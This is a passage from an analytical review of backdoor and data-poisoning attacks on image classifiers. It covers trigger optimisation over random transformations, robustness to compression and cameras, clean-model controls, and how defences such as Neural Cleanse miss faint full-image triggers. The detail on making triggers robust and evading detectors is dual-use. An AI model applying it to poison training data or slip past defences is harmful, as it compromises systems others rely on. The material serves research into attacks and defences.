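Supporters of faint triggers need only claim that an L-infinity limit helps poisoned images get past human reviewers. Zeng and colleagues introduce the limit for that purpose, and Abbasi and colleagues count correctly labelled poisoned images among the attacks that make human review ineffective. A person checking a dataset sees pictures and labels, not 512-dimensional features. Defeating that check is a real advantage even if software can still find the backdoor.

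A norm bound is also easy to verify, because anyone with the original and triggered images can calculate the largest change and get the same answer. Feature and parameter scores, by contrast, depend on the architecture, the layer, the random seed and sometimes the way researchers map the features. The norm bound also applies to every pixel, whereas SSIM averages over the image and can miss a conspicuous mark.

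Measuring most internal footprints also requires the trigger or a list of the poisoned images. Among the measures that Tajalli and colleagues use, only channel influence can be computed from the model's weights alone. A large footprint therefore shows that evidence exists, but a defender with ordinary access might not find it. Tajalli and colleagues accept this and describe their measures as tools for evaluation, not detection.

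These arguments justify reporting the bound, but they don't show that it hides the trigger from other observers. Zeng and colleagues found that their basic trigger contains high-frequency patterns that simple software can recognise from the image alone. A limit of 16/255 on the training images also doesn't prevent someone monitoring live inputs from noticing a trigger applied at 48/255.

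## Whether random transformations make triggers generalise

An L-infinity budget limits how much a trigger changes an image, but images often undergo other changes before they reach a model. A website may compress a photograph, a program may crop it, and a camera usually captures a printed square from a different angle each time. Attackers and defenders therefore both experiment with random transformations, but at different times.

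While designing the trigger, an attacker may apply random transformations to her triggered images so that gradient descent finds a pattern that survives them. During training, the victim may crop or mirror each photograph differently each time it is used. This practice, called data augmentation, improves accuracy on ordinary images and is not intended as a defence against backdoors. Once the model is in use, a defender may transform each input before classification to try to break any trigger in it. A trigger can survive the victim's augmentation and still fail when a defender mirrors the input image.

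### Averaging over transformations

The attacker's method is known as expectation over transformation. Zeng and colleagues, who use it in one of their experiments, credit it to *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018). It is common in adversarial attacks, especially on objects that a camera will photograph and against defences that transform the input. For a trigger with an L-infinity budget, the attacker's problem is to

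minimise E[ L(f(T(x + δ)), t) ] over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

T is a random transformation, such as a shift by a random number of pixels. E is the average over random images x and random transformations T. As in Narcissus, f is the surrogate model, L is the loss and t is the target label. If T never changes the image, this is the Narcissus objective.

The attacker optimises the trigger with the same steps as before, but draws a random transformation for each photograph and calculates the loss on the transformed image. If a transformation shifts the image by one pixel, the trigger's fifth entry lands on the sixth pixel and gets its gradient from there. An entry's value keeps changing in one direction only if that change helps at most of the positions where the entry may land.

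The method doesn't guarantee that the trigger will work under every transformation, because a trigger that works at nine angles and always fails at a tenth can still have a low average loss.

An adversarial pattern attacks a model that is already trained, so it must still work after being transformed without the model learning to recognise it. A backdoored model trains on the trigger after the attacker designs it, and may learn to recognise transformed copies even if the attacker didn't design the trigger with transformations in mind.

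### A row of eight pixels

An example with a row of eight pixels shows which patterns the averaging favours. The row wraps around, so a pattern shifted off one end reappears at the other. The trigger raises or lowers each pixel by the same amount, and a transformation shifts the trigger by 0 or 1 pixel with equal probability. If raised pixels count as +1 and lowered pixels as −1, a pattern can be compared with its shifted copy by multiplying their values at each pixel and averaging the eight products. The average is 1 if the two are identical and −1 if they are opposite.

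| Pattern | No shift | Shift of one pixel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| + − + − + − + − | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| + + − − + + − − | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| + + + + − − − − | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Shifting the alternating pattern by one pixel inverts it, so the responses of a filter that matches it cancel on average. A pattern made of blocks of four pixels mostly overlaps with its shifted copy, so averaging over shifts favours coarser patterns.

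This robustness has a cost when the budget is fixed. Suppose the model's score for "bird" comes from a single filter over the row, with these weights:

5, −1, 5, −1, 1, −5, 1, −5

They are the sum of a fine alternating pattern of strength 3 and a coarse pattern of strength 2 in blocks of four. The next table shows how much each trigger raises the score when all its entries are at the limit ε.

| Trigger | No shift | Shift of one pixel | Average |
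|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 24ε | −24ε | 0 |
| Blocks of four | 16ε | 8ε | 12ε |

The alternating trigger is the best choice when images aren't shifted, because it matches the sign of every weight. With shifts, no trigger has a higher average effect than blocks of four, but on unshifted images the blocks have a third less effect than the alternating trigger. To make up the difference, an attacker would have to raise the budget by half, for example from 16/255 to 24/255.

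Coarse patterns also leave her fewer options. There are 256 ways to assign a plus or minus to eight pixels, but only four ways to assign them to two fixed blocks of four. The most robust pattern raises every pixel equally and survives any shift. But it only makes the picture brighter, and this filter would not respond to it because the filter's weights add up to zero.

The example treats the filter's weights as fixed, so it leaves out what the model learns from the poisoned images.

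### Teaching a model to recognise a moved patch

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, tested what happens when the trigger on live inputs differs slightly from the one in training. They trained two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10 with a black-and-grey square of 3×3 pixels in the bottom right corner. When they moved the square by two or three pixels on the test images, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to below 50%. The ASR also fell sharply when they darkened the grey pixels, but not when they lightened them. This fits the earlier finding that a trigger can be brighter on live inputs than in training.

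The drop after such a small move is partly due to how the researchers prepared the training set. They cropped the photographs at random before adding the square, so the square was always in the same place. If a data supplier submits patched images and the victim then crops them at random, the square's position varies during training, which may make the model less sensitive to where the square appears.

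Li and colleagues turned this weakness into a defence that transforms each input before the model classifies it. One version mirrors the image. The other shrinks it by a few pixels and puts it at a random position on a black background of the original size. Shrinking a 32×32 image by four pixels allows 25 positions and also makes the patch slightly smaller. The defender doesn't need clean data, retraining or access to the model's weights. On ResNet-34, mirroring lowered clean accuracy from 94.1% to 93.6%, and shrinking by four pixels lowered it to 91.4%.

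The researchers then trained models on images that they had randomly mirrored and shrunk by up to four pixels. The table shows the ASR on ResNet-34 in per cent. The faded patch is the same kind of square blended in at 20%. The last attack follows Turner and colleagues, with correct labels and a symmetrical trigger.

| Attack | Training images | No defence | Mirrored | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
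|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | ordinary | 100 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| Patch | transformed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Faded patch | ordinary | 100 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| Faded patch | transformed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Correct labels | ordinary | 98.7 | 98.8 | 24.2 | 4.8 |
| Correct labels | transformed | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 98.7 |

Training on randomly transformed images restored every attack that the defence had broken. Shrinking an image leaves a black border, and if only the poisoned images had one, the model could have learned the border as a second trigger. Li and colleagues transformed the clean training images as well to rule this out.

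In this experiment, the trigger stayed the same, but the model learned to recognise the square in more places and sizes, though only within the range it had seen. When the defender shrank images by more than four pixels, the ASR dropped sharply. A defender can therefore still defeat the attack with transformations outside the attacker's range, but stronger transformations also lower clean accuracy. The defender could limit that loss by training on strongly transformed images, but if the training set contains poisoned images, this would probably teach the model to recognise the trigger under the same transformations.

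Varying the trigger also requires more poisoned images. Li and colleagues poisoned about 2.5% of the training set (a quarter of the target class) in the attack with correct labels, and 20% or more in the other two attacks. On VGG-19, training on transformed images lowered the correct-label attack's ASR on untransformed test images from 95.6% to 86.0%. The ASR fell further as they widened the range of shrinking, probably because each poisoned image shows only one version of the trigger.

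Patches survive some transformations. When Li and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 20 out of 255 to the test images, ResNet-34's clean accuracy fell to 36.4%, but the patch still worked every time. Changing the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation also had little effect on the patch, so a defender has to move it to disrupt it.

### Crops and flips in the victim's own training

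Data augmentation can stop a model from learning a small patch. If each crop shifts the image by up to two pixels in each direction, there are 25 possible shifts, and nine of them keep a 3×3 square in the corner whole. Just one leaves the square in its original place, and mirroring moves it to the other side half of the time, so the model sees it there in only 2% of cases.

Turner and colleagues compared two trigger layouts, each with and without random mirroring and two-pixel crops, using correctly labelled photographs and "frog" as the target class. The first layout, a square in one corner, became essentially ineffective with these augmentations. The second has a copy of the square in each of the four corners, mirrored so that the arrangement looks the same after a left–right flip. At least one copy stays whole whichever way the crop shifts the image.

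The two layouts worked about equally well without augmentation, but the four-corner trigger worked better with augmentation than without it. Turner and colleagues suggest that augmentation makes the photographs harder to classify, so the model relies more on the trigger. Because they tested each layout under both conditions, the difference is good evidence that augmentation helped, although they report it for only one class. They worked out by hand which arrangement would stay recognisable after the victim's transformations, rather than optimising the layout over random transformations.

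The one-corner trigger's failure may be specific to clean-label poisoning, where the poisoned images are correctly labelled and the model can learn from the frog instead of the square. In Zeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a patch on mislabelled images worked well even though the victim cropped and mirrored the images.

Narcissus also worked when the victim's training used augmentation, which included random crops on all three datasets, mirroring on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and rotation on Tiny-ImageNet and the face dataset. Its trigger was optimised without random transformations, so expectation over transformation can't explain this. A simpler explanation is that a pattern covering the whole image is hard to crop out. If a crop shifts a 32×32 image by four pixels vertically and horizontally, 77% of the pattern remains.

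Zeng and colleagues didn't train a victim model without augmentation, so their results don't show whether augmentation strengthened the attack, as it did with the four-corner trigger, or slightly weakened it. Augmentation also happens only during training, so the attack's success isn't evidence that the trigger would still work if a defender mirrored or shrank the live input.

### Triggers in front of a camera

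A camera changes the trigger's position, size, angle and colour at once. To test the trigger under these changes, Li and colleagues printed CIFAR-10 images that contained the square and photographed them from near and far. They also photographed pictures unlike anything in CIFAR-10, with the trigger added. The model trained with transformations classified every photograph they show as the target class, "deer", while the ordinary backdoored model classified none as deer. The comparison is fair because the models differed only in the transformations, but Li and colleagues show only a handful of pictures and report no success rate.

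Variation in the size and angle of the squares in the training photographs may also explain why Gu and colleagues' detector responded to a real Post-it note. *DETOUR* introduces such variation on purpose.

Zeng and colleagues tried expectation over transformation in their physical version of Narcissus. They replaced the full-image trigger, which is impractical in front of a camera, with an 8×8-pixel square for 64×64-pixel images. While optimising the square, they placed it at random positions, rotated it and changed its hue. They then added it at random positions and angles to 50 bullfrog photographs from Tiny-ImageNet (0.05% of the training set) and kept the correct labels.

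For comparison, the researchers trained two other models on the same number of photographs, one with a white square as the trigger and the other with a square of random noise. They displayed each trigger on a phone in front of the camera, and only the optimised square made its model output "bullfrog". They describe their attack as the first clean-label attack to work in the physical world.

This test supports optimising a patch, but it's weak evidence that the random transformations help. All three squares appeared at random positions and angles in the training images, so that variation can't explain why only one worked. Zeng and colleagues didn't test a square optimised without random transformations, and their evidence is a video demonstration with no success rate. The result also doesn't apply to faint patterns over the whole image.

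### Lossy compression

Lossy compression shrinks image files by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss, much of it the fine detail that faint triggers often depend on. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, compressed and restored both clean and poisoned images before training, as would happen if someone stored or sent the dataset. Their main tests used a codec (a program that compresses and restores images) based on a neural network.

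The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for three faint triggers and two convolutional networks. FTrojan, the only attack not described earlier, slightly changes an image's frequencies, which spreads the trigger over all its pixels.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 77.6 | 16.7 |
| BppAttack | 44.2 | 13.1 |
| FTrojan | 12.5 | 10.7 |

Warping survived best on ResNet-18, possibly because it moves larger shapes as well as fine detail, but it mostly failed on MobileNetV2. On German traffic signs, Narcissus reached 17.3% and *Sleeper Agent* 10.0%. Li, Chen and Chen don't give uncompressed results for these two attacks on the same dataset, so compression may not explain all of the weakness.

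They also ran the closest thing to a controlled test of expectation over transformation on a faint trigger. They modified the Narcissus method by inserting a codec between the triggered image and the surrogate model, so that the gradients passed through the compression. On traffic signs compressed with that codec, the ASR rose from 23.5% with the ordinary trigger to 67.5% with the new one. With a different neural codec, the new trigger's ASR fell to 11.1%.

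Optimising through a transformation can therefore help a lot if the attacker knows which one to expect. But the researchers used the same codec at every step, so T was fixed rather than random. They didn't try the ordinary trigger on the second codec, so it isn't clear whether the optimisation made no difference there or made the trigger less effective. Drawing a different codec or quality setting at each step might produce a trigger that works with more of them, but they didn't test this.

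Another attack in the same paper compresses the poisoned images unevenly, so that alternate squares of a checkerboard keep more detail, and the model learns this unevenness as the trigger. The researchers tried a coarse checkerboard of four squares and a fine one of 64. They compressed the traffic-sign images a second time as JPEG files or, in a separate test, blurred all the training images. They also trained a simple detector on each pattern, where guessing would score 50%.

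| Measure, in per cent | Four large squares | 64 small squares |
|---|---|---|
| ASR after JPEG compression at quality 75 | 95.7 | 88.9 |
| ASR after JPEG compression at quality 50 | 79.6 | 73.3 |
| ASR after strong blurring of the training images | 96.2 | 80.7 |
| Accuracy of the detector | 86.9 | 71.0 |

The coarse pattern survived better in all three tests, as the row of eight pixels would suggest, but it was easier to detect. The parallel is loose, because the researchers chose both patterns by hand and the trigger isn't a fixed change to the pixels. Still, making a faint trigger coarser to protect it from compression may also make it easier for software to detect.

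### Four meanings of "generalise"

A trigger generalises across images if the same pattern works on photographs of many different things. Random transformations aren't necessary for this, because averaging over photographs is enough. Li and colleagues showed this by using a universal perturbation, optimised on a clean model, as the trigger in mislabelled images. The trigger reached an attack success rate of 100% on both of their networks.

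A universal perturbation that works across images can still fail when those images are transformed. When Li and colleagues mirrored the triggered images, the perturbation's ASR fell to 0.7% on ResNet-34 and 3.6% on VGG-19. Shrinking the images by four pixels reduced it to 6.2% and 12.4%, compared with 1.5% and 1.6% for the patch. Neither design therefore has much of an advantage when the model was trained with the trigger in only one position. Training on transformed images made the patch effective despite transformations, but Li and colleagues didn't test this with the universal perturbation.

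There is strong evidence that randomly mirroring and shrinking the training images helps patch triggers generalise. The victim's own crops and flips can also help if the attacker arranges the patch to suit them. For faint optimised triggers, the case for expectation over transformation is mostly theoretical, because none of these experiments compares a faint trigger optimised over random shifts, flips or crops with the same kind of trigger optimised without them.

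A trigger generalises across models if it is made on a surrogate and also works on the victim's network. Narcissus transferred well between architectures without random transformations in its optimisation, so they aren't necessary for this kind of generalisation either. They might still improve transfer by making the trigger rely less on details that only one network responds to, but Zeng and colleagues' tests don't isolate this effect.

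The last meaning is that a backdoor also responds to triggers that were absent from the training set. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, study an attacker who poisons the data with a single trigger, the anchor, and later uses a family of different ones. They define the trigger generalisation gap as

gap = max(0, ASR of the anchor − average ASR of the family)

If the anchor works on 98% of images and the family on 93%, the gap is five percentage points.

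Their explanation uses distances between the model's internal features. Suppose images with the anchor form a tight cluster, and at its centre the target class leads the next best class by a score of γ. Suppose also that moving a distance d away from the centre changes the score of any class by at most K × d. In the worst case, the target class loses that much and a rival gains as much, so the lead shrinks by 2K × d. If nearly all images with a new trigger lie within a distance ρ of the anchor's centre, the new trigger works on nearly all of them whenever

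2Kρ < γ

For example, with a lead of 6 and K = 1, ρ must be below 3. The new trigger can look quite different from the anchor, as long as the model represents the two similarly.

Feng and colleagues choose the family by this closeness on a surrogate model, not by randomly transforming the anchor. They report a high ASR for the family and a small gap, and find that closeness in the features matters more than how the candidate triggers are generated. Their theory assumes that the anchor forms a tight cluster and that distances on the surrogate are a good enough guide to the victim's model, though they accept that the second assumption may not always hold. Their method doesn't estimate K for the whole model, so the inequality explains how the attack could work but can't be used to predict whether a particular trigger will.

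The same reasoning may explain why a moved patch fails. Mirroring an image moves the square to another corner, where it is in effect a new trigger for a model trained with it in only one corner. Li and colleagues identified the channels in each layer that contributed most to the model's output. The ordinary backdoored model used nearly the same channels for images with a transformed patch as for clean images. After training with random transformations, the model used nearly the same channels for images with a transformed patch as for images with the original patch.

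## Whether the trigger reveals a planted backdoor or an existing weakness

A high attack success rate (ASR) shows that a trigger works, but not that poisoning made it work. A Narcissus attacker optimises her trigger on a surrogate model trained only on clean images. If the trigger raises the surrogate's confidence in "bird", it may do the same to any model trained on similar photographs, even an unpoisoned one. The trigger would then be a universal perturbation, and she could have used it without altering the training set.

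Whether the weakness was planted or already existed affects how the victim should respond. Checking the training data helps if poisoning is responsible, but not if a model trained on clean data has the same weakness. The distinction also affects comparisons between trigger designs, because an optimised trigger may achieve part of its attack success rate (ASR) without any poisoning.

An arbitrary patch rarely leaves doubt about whether it reveals a planted backdoor or an existing weakness. In Zeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the patch hardly worked when the labels were correct, so it can't have fooled the model by itself. Nearly all of its success with false labels must come from what the model learned.

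### The clean-model control

To settle the question, researchers can test the trigger at the same strength on a second model, trained in the same way on the same photographs but without triggers or false labels:

effect of poisoning = ASR on the poisoned model − ASR on the clean model

Suppose an optimised trigger has an attack success rate (ASR) of 95% on the poisoned model and 60% on the clean one. Poisoning then explains 35 percentage points of the ASR. If an arbitrary patch had an ASR of 95% on the poisoned model and 1% on the clean one, poisoning would explain 94 points, even though both attacks succeed equally often on the poisoned model.

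The difference alone can also mislead. In the first case, the trigger already worked on 60% of images, so poisoning could add at most 40 points. If the trigger still works on all of those images, poisoning has made it work on 35 of every 40 remaining images. A strong backdoor can therefore produce a small difference, which is a reason to report both rates.

The trigger has to be equally strong in the tests of the clean and poisoned models, because many attacks use a stronger trigger at test time than during training. Suppose a trigger fools the clean model 10% of the time at 16/255 and 60% of the time at 48/255, and fools the poisoned model 95% of the time at 48/255. Researchers who tested the clean model at the lower strength and the poisoned model at the higher one would attribute 85 percentage points of the success rate to poisoning instead of 35.

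The clean model also shouldn't be the surrogate. The attacker fitted the trigger to the surrogate, so it will probably work better on that model than on a new one. Testing several clean models trained with different random seeds would give a more reliable figure.

Some weaknesses don't show up in the clean model's ASR. The universal perturbation that Yu and colleagues used as a trigger was not aimed at any class. It might make a clean model misclassify many images, but there is no particular reason for those errors to fall in the attacker's target class. Poisoning might then only determine which wrong answer the model gives. To detect this, researchers also need the clean model's accuracy on triggered images.

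### Controls in published attacks

In their test of random wrong labels on traffic signs, Gu and colleagues found that a detector without the backdoor still classified most signs with the yellow square correctly.

The clean-model control matters more for optimised triggers, as Huynh and colleagues' results for COMBAT show. They tested their trigger with and without the term that discourages it from fooling a clean classifier. The two versions' attack success rates on poisoned models differed by only three points, but poisoning accounted for 3.4 points of the rate without the term and 91.1 points with it.

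The evidence for Narcissus is less clear. Zeng and colleagues report ASRs for a clean model of 0.44% on CIFAR-10, 0.00% on PubFig and 0.13% on Tiny-ImageNet. If they measured these with the Narcissus trigger, the figures would show that it relies on a planted backdoor rather than an existing weakness. But the April 2022 version of the paper doesn't say which trigger, if any, they added to the images.

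The column is most likely a baseline without a trigger, since its figures are about what a clean model would score on untriggered images. The CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 4.41% of test images. If its mistakes fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, it would label about 0.49% of the other images "bird". The same calculation gives 0.08% for PubFig and 0.18% for Tiny-ImageNet. The paper also repeats the 0.44% in a comparison of other triggers, although a real control would probably need a separate figure for each trigger. The same version of the paper reports no test of the magnified trigger, at 48/255, on a clean model.

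Tajalli and colleagues' results provide an indirect check. On Imagenette, Narcissus had an ASR of 86.1% at 5% poisoning but only 13.6% at 0.3%. If they used the same trigger at both rates, and poisoning doesn't make a model less sensitive to it, a clean model's ASR should be no higher than about 13.6%. Poisoning would then explain at least 72 of the 86.1 points. By the same reasoning, it would explain at least 38 of the 70.9 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the ASR was about 99% or more at both rates, so the comparison can't show whether a clean model's ASR would be low.

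These estimates come from single training runs, but they make it likely that Narcissus is more than a universal perturbation on at least one dataset. They don't show how much poisoning contributed to its best-known result, 97.4% on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images.

### Comparing the response of channels

Tajalli and colleagues' combined score includes a similar comparison inside the model. For each channel in the last convolutional layer, they divide the change that the trigger causes in the backdoored model by the change it causes in a clean one. This removes the part of the response that comes from the trigger's size alone. In an invented example, a strong full-image pattern changes a channel's output by 12 in the backdoored model and by 10 in the clean one, a ratio of 1.2. A patch changes it by only 3 in the backdoored model and 0.5 in the clean one, but its ratio is 6 because most of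 the response to the patch is absent from the clean model.

The published figures are for the combined score, not for this ratio alone. The score was fairly stable, typically varying by about 7% when the researchers retrained four of the attacks with other random seeds. The table shows the score beside the ASR for five ResNet-18 models.

| Attack and dataset | Poisoning rate | ASR | Combined score |
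|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch, CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 100% | 23.1 |
| Blend, CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 94.8% | 3.94 |
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 98.9% | 2.13 |
| Narcissus, Imagenette | 5% | 86.1% | 2.64 |
| Narcissus, Imagenette | 0.3% | 13.6% | 2.13 |

The patch's high score fits the view that its effect comes almost entirely from poisoning, but a low score doesn't show that a trigger exploits an existing weakness. Blend scores far closer to Narcissus than to the patch, although its trigger is an arbitrary picture. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, a blended picture hardly worked when the poisoned images had correct labels, so a clean model would hardly ever have given the target label. A large trigger can change a clean model's channels a lot without pushing the answer towards any particular class.

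The two Imagenette models are a clearer warning, because their scores are close even though the backdoor works in one and mostly fails in the other. Unlike the clean-model control, which measures the model's predictions, the ratio measures how strongly channels react. Tajalli and colleagues don't report an ASR for their clean models or state which of the two Narcissus strengths they used for the ratio.

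### Triggers in models that nobody poisoned

Optimised patterns that make large changes to pixels can also exploit an ordinary model. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched normally trained models for small patterns that make the model mistake one class for another. Their method allows large changes to individual pixels but penalises the number of pixels changed. For CIFAR-10, they optimised each pattern on 100 images and tested it on different images.

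The patterns worked on an average of 78.2% of images across all pairs of classes in a clean CIFAR-10 model. One pattern made the model classify 83% of planes as dogs by changing 39 of the 1,024 pixels, about the area of a 6×6 square. On a public ImageNet model, a pattern of 822 pixels, less than 2% of the image, caused 70% of loggerhead turtles to be classified as kangaroos. The search took about four minutes.

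For comparison, the researchers optimised universal perturbations on the same models, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, half of what Narcissus uses in training images. These worked on 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images on average, but on eight pairs of ImageNet classes, none worked on more than 14% of images.

The CIFAR-10 results show that the objection to optimised triggers is realistic, but they probably overstate what a Narcissus trigger would do to a clean victim. Each of these patterns only had to work on images from one class, and the researchers optimised it on the model they then attacked. A Narcissus trigger has to work on images from every class except the target and transfer from a surrogate model to the victim.

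Tao and colleagues call such patterns natural backdoors and trace them to an uneven distribution of simple visual features in the training data. If one person in a face dataset always wears an unusual pair of glasses, a model may learn to recognise the glasses instead of the face. The model could then identify anyone wearing those glasses as that person, although nobody has altered the data. So even a pattern that no one optimised can act as a trigger on a clean model if it is common in one class.

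Trigger inversion is a type of defence that searches a model for a small input change that sends images to a given class. Such changes also exist for ordinary models, so a detector that treated every one as proof of tampering would flag those models too. These detectors therefore compare classes and report a backdoor only if the pattern for one class is abnormally small beside the others, usually when a statistic called the anomaly index exceeds 2.

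A fixed size limit wouldn't work as well, because the normal size varies between models. Tao and colleagues found an average of 33 pixels for a clean model that reads house numbers. After they trained the model to resist such patterns, the average rose to 83, and accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Comparing classes within one model avoids this problem, but it can't prove that someone planted the pattern. The person with the unusual glasses might stand out from every other class even if nobody planted a backdoor.

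The clean-model control usually can't help a defender. It requires the trigger and a clean version of the training data, and a defender who had that data could just use the clean model. The control mainly helps researchers establish what an attack does.

A planted trigger can still affect a model differently from a universal perturbation when an image contains both. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, used 300 clean images to compute a universal perturbation from a suspect model, then added it to each image being tested. Clean images tend to change label, while images with a planted trigger tend to keep the target label. On CIFAR-10, the method identified 99.76% of triggered images. The planted trigger evidently influenced the model's output more strongly than the perturbation did. An optimised trigger might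 be harder to detect this way, because it may rely on the same features as the perturbation.

### Overlap as part of the design

Supporters of optimised triggers can reply that some effect on a clean model is intended. Zeng and colleagues describe their ideal trigger as the most robust and representative feature of the target class, one that should push any image towards that class. Training needs to change the model less if it already responds to the trigger.

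In the earlier linear example, an optimised trigger at 16/255 raised a clean model's score for "bird" by 1.93. Suppose "frog" leads "bird" by 5 on some photograph and the trigger doesn't affect the "frog" score. Poisoning then has to add just over 3 points to the trigger's effect for "bird" to overtake "frog". With an arbitrary patch, which has almost no effect on a clean model, poisoning has to add nearly all 5.

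At 48/255, however, the same optimised trigger raises the score by 5.78, which is enough to change the answer without any poisoning. The overlap that reduces the number of poisoned images needed can therefore make them unnecessary for some photographs, and tripling the trigger's strength makes this true of more photographs. The overlap might explain why Narcissus needs so few poisoned images, but it also makes a control with the magnified trigger more important.

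COMBAT also makes it less clear how much overlap an attacker needs. Its generator is trained not to fool a clean classifier, yet it did better than Narcissus without the tripling. But a Narcissus attacker, unlike COMBAT's, doesn't have images from every class, so she may have to rely more on features that clean models already use.

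## Whether defences that search for triggers or poisoned data find them

A defender who can't train a clean model for comparison has to look for other signs of a backdoor. The buyer of a finished model can search the model for a trigger. The operator of a camera system can test each image as it arrives. Someone who trains on data from many contributors can search the training set for poisoned images. Each method makes assumptions about the trigger, and many of them hold better for a patch than for a faint pattern.

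### Neural Cleanse

Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse, the best-known form of trigger inversion, for a defender who has a model and some correctly labelled images but doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor or which class it would target. They reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut to its target class. A single change has to be large to make a clean model classify every frog, truck and dog as a "bird", but a change no larger than the patch is enough if the model has a patch backdoor targeting that class.

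For each class t, the defender looks for a mask m and a pattern p that

minimise Σ L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), t) + λ‖m‖₁

The sum runs over her clean images, and the expression inside f is the formula for a patch trigger. The left-hand term falls as the model becomes more confident in t. The right-hand term penalises a large mask, and λ sets the balance between the terms. The mask has one value per pixel, shared by the three colours, so a fully replaced 3×3 square has a size of 9. The recovered pattern may differ from the attacker's patch, because the search favours the smallest change that makes the model predict t.

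The defender repeats the search for every class and checks whether one mask is abnormally small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the calculation, and the invented mask sizes below illustrate it.

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 62 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Car | 55 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Bird | 9 | 47 | 5.28 |
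| Cat | 48 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Deer | 57 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Dog | 52 | 4 | 0.45 |
| Frog | 60 | 4 | 0.45 |
| Horse | 50 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Ship | 66 | 10 | 1.12 |
| Truck | 71 | 15 | 1.69 |

The median mask size is 56, halfway between 55 and 57. The median of the ten sizes' distances from 56 is 6, which is the median absolute deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 8.9, an estimate of the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Each class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 8.9. The index for "bird" is far above the usual threshold of 2 and its mask is smaller than the others, so the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor with "bird" as the target.

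The test is robust because it uses the median, which one tiny mask hardly moves. But using the median also requires most classes to be free of backdoors, which Wang and colleagues assume is the case.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation* overstates the evidence when it says that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. If a clean model's mask sizes followed a bell curve, each class's mask would have a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations below the median size. A clean model with ten classes would then have about a 21% chance of at least one such mask, assuming the sizes were independent.

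### Why the search can miss a faint trigger

The mask formula can describe a full-image trigger, but only with a large mask. Replacing a mid-grey pixel (value 0.5) with black or white changes its value by 0.5, so a change of 16/255 needs a mask value of about 0.125. Over all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, this gives a mask size of about 128, more than twice the median in the example. At 48/255, the strength that Narcissus uses on live inputs, the mask size is about 385.

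A backdoor with this trigger still sets an upper limit on the mask size for "bird", but the limit is above the mask sizes the other classes need, so it doesn't help the defender. The search will probably find a smaller pattern. If that pattern were size 45, the median and the median absolute deviation would stay the same, and the index for "bird" would be 1.24. The mask would have to be smaller than about 38 for the index to reach the threshold.

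Zeng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 model with 25 Narcissus images in its training set. They gave the defence 5,000 clean images, but it flagged no class. TABOR, a later version that also inspects the loss during the search, found nothing either. According to the researchers, both methods failed because they rely on the trigger being localised. When the trigger is spread over the whole image, the recovered pattern tends to be inaccurate, and the patterns recovered for the other classes cover the whole image too.

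Tests of other faint triggers had similar results. For the hidden text and penalised noise described earlier, Li and colleagues report maximum anomaly indices between 1.22 and 1.80. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the maximum was 0.81 for one version of the attack and 1.65 for another, compared with 1.32 for a clean model. Neural Cleanse therefore gave the clean model a more suspicious score than one of the backdoored models. All of these tests come from papers that propose the attacks, and each covers only a few models.

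Tao and colleagues point out that Neural Cleanse's search can also settle on a mask with many small values instead of a few large ones, because it multiplies the mask by the pattern while optimising both. The pattern gets almost no gradient where the mask is near zero, since it hardly affects the image there, and the mask gets almost none where the pattern is close to the original pixel. To make a clean CIFAR-10 model classify planes as dogs, Neural Cleanse changed 725 pixels, compared with 39 for Tao and colleagues' own method, and still succeeded on only 66% of images. This makes the target class harder to spot, because even a clean class can produce a widely spread pattern.

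Even a perfect search wouldn't solve the problem. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives the example of triggers that imitate natural reflections. They look unobtrusive but have a large L1 norm, so Neural Cleanse may reconstruct one without flagging it. The paper also shows a pattern with near-perfect success for a class that nobody had poisoned.

The defender could replace the mask penalty with a limit on how much each pixel can change, which would match how faint triggers are designed. But universal perturbations also change the predictions of clean models, so the defender would still have to show that the target class was abnormally vulnerable.

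### Inversion with other objectives

Later methods no longer require the trigger to be small in the image. FeatureRE (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) instead constrains the model's internal features, searching for an image change that moves the features of many different images into a common region. The change can affect every pixel, so the method can in principle recover a warp. It relies on triggered images having features clearly separate from those of clean images.

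Unicorn (2023), from the same group, learns a transformation φ along with the mask and the pattern:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ p)

The transformation φ turns the image into another representation, the mask selects which part of it to replace, and φ⁻¹ turns the altered representation back into an image. If φ changes nothing, this is the patch formula. A trigger that alters every pixel may alter only a small part of a suitable representation. For example, if φ calculates frequencies, the trigger may change only one of them. Unicorn assumes that such a transformation exists and that the search can find it.

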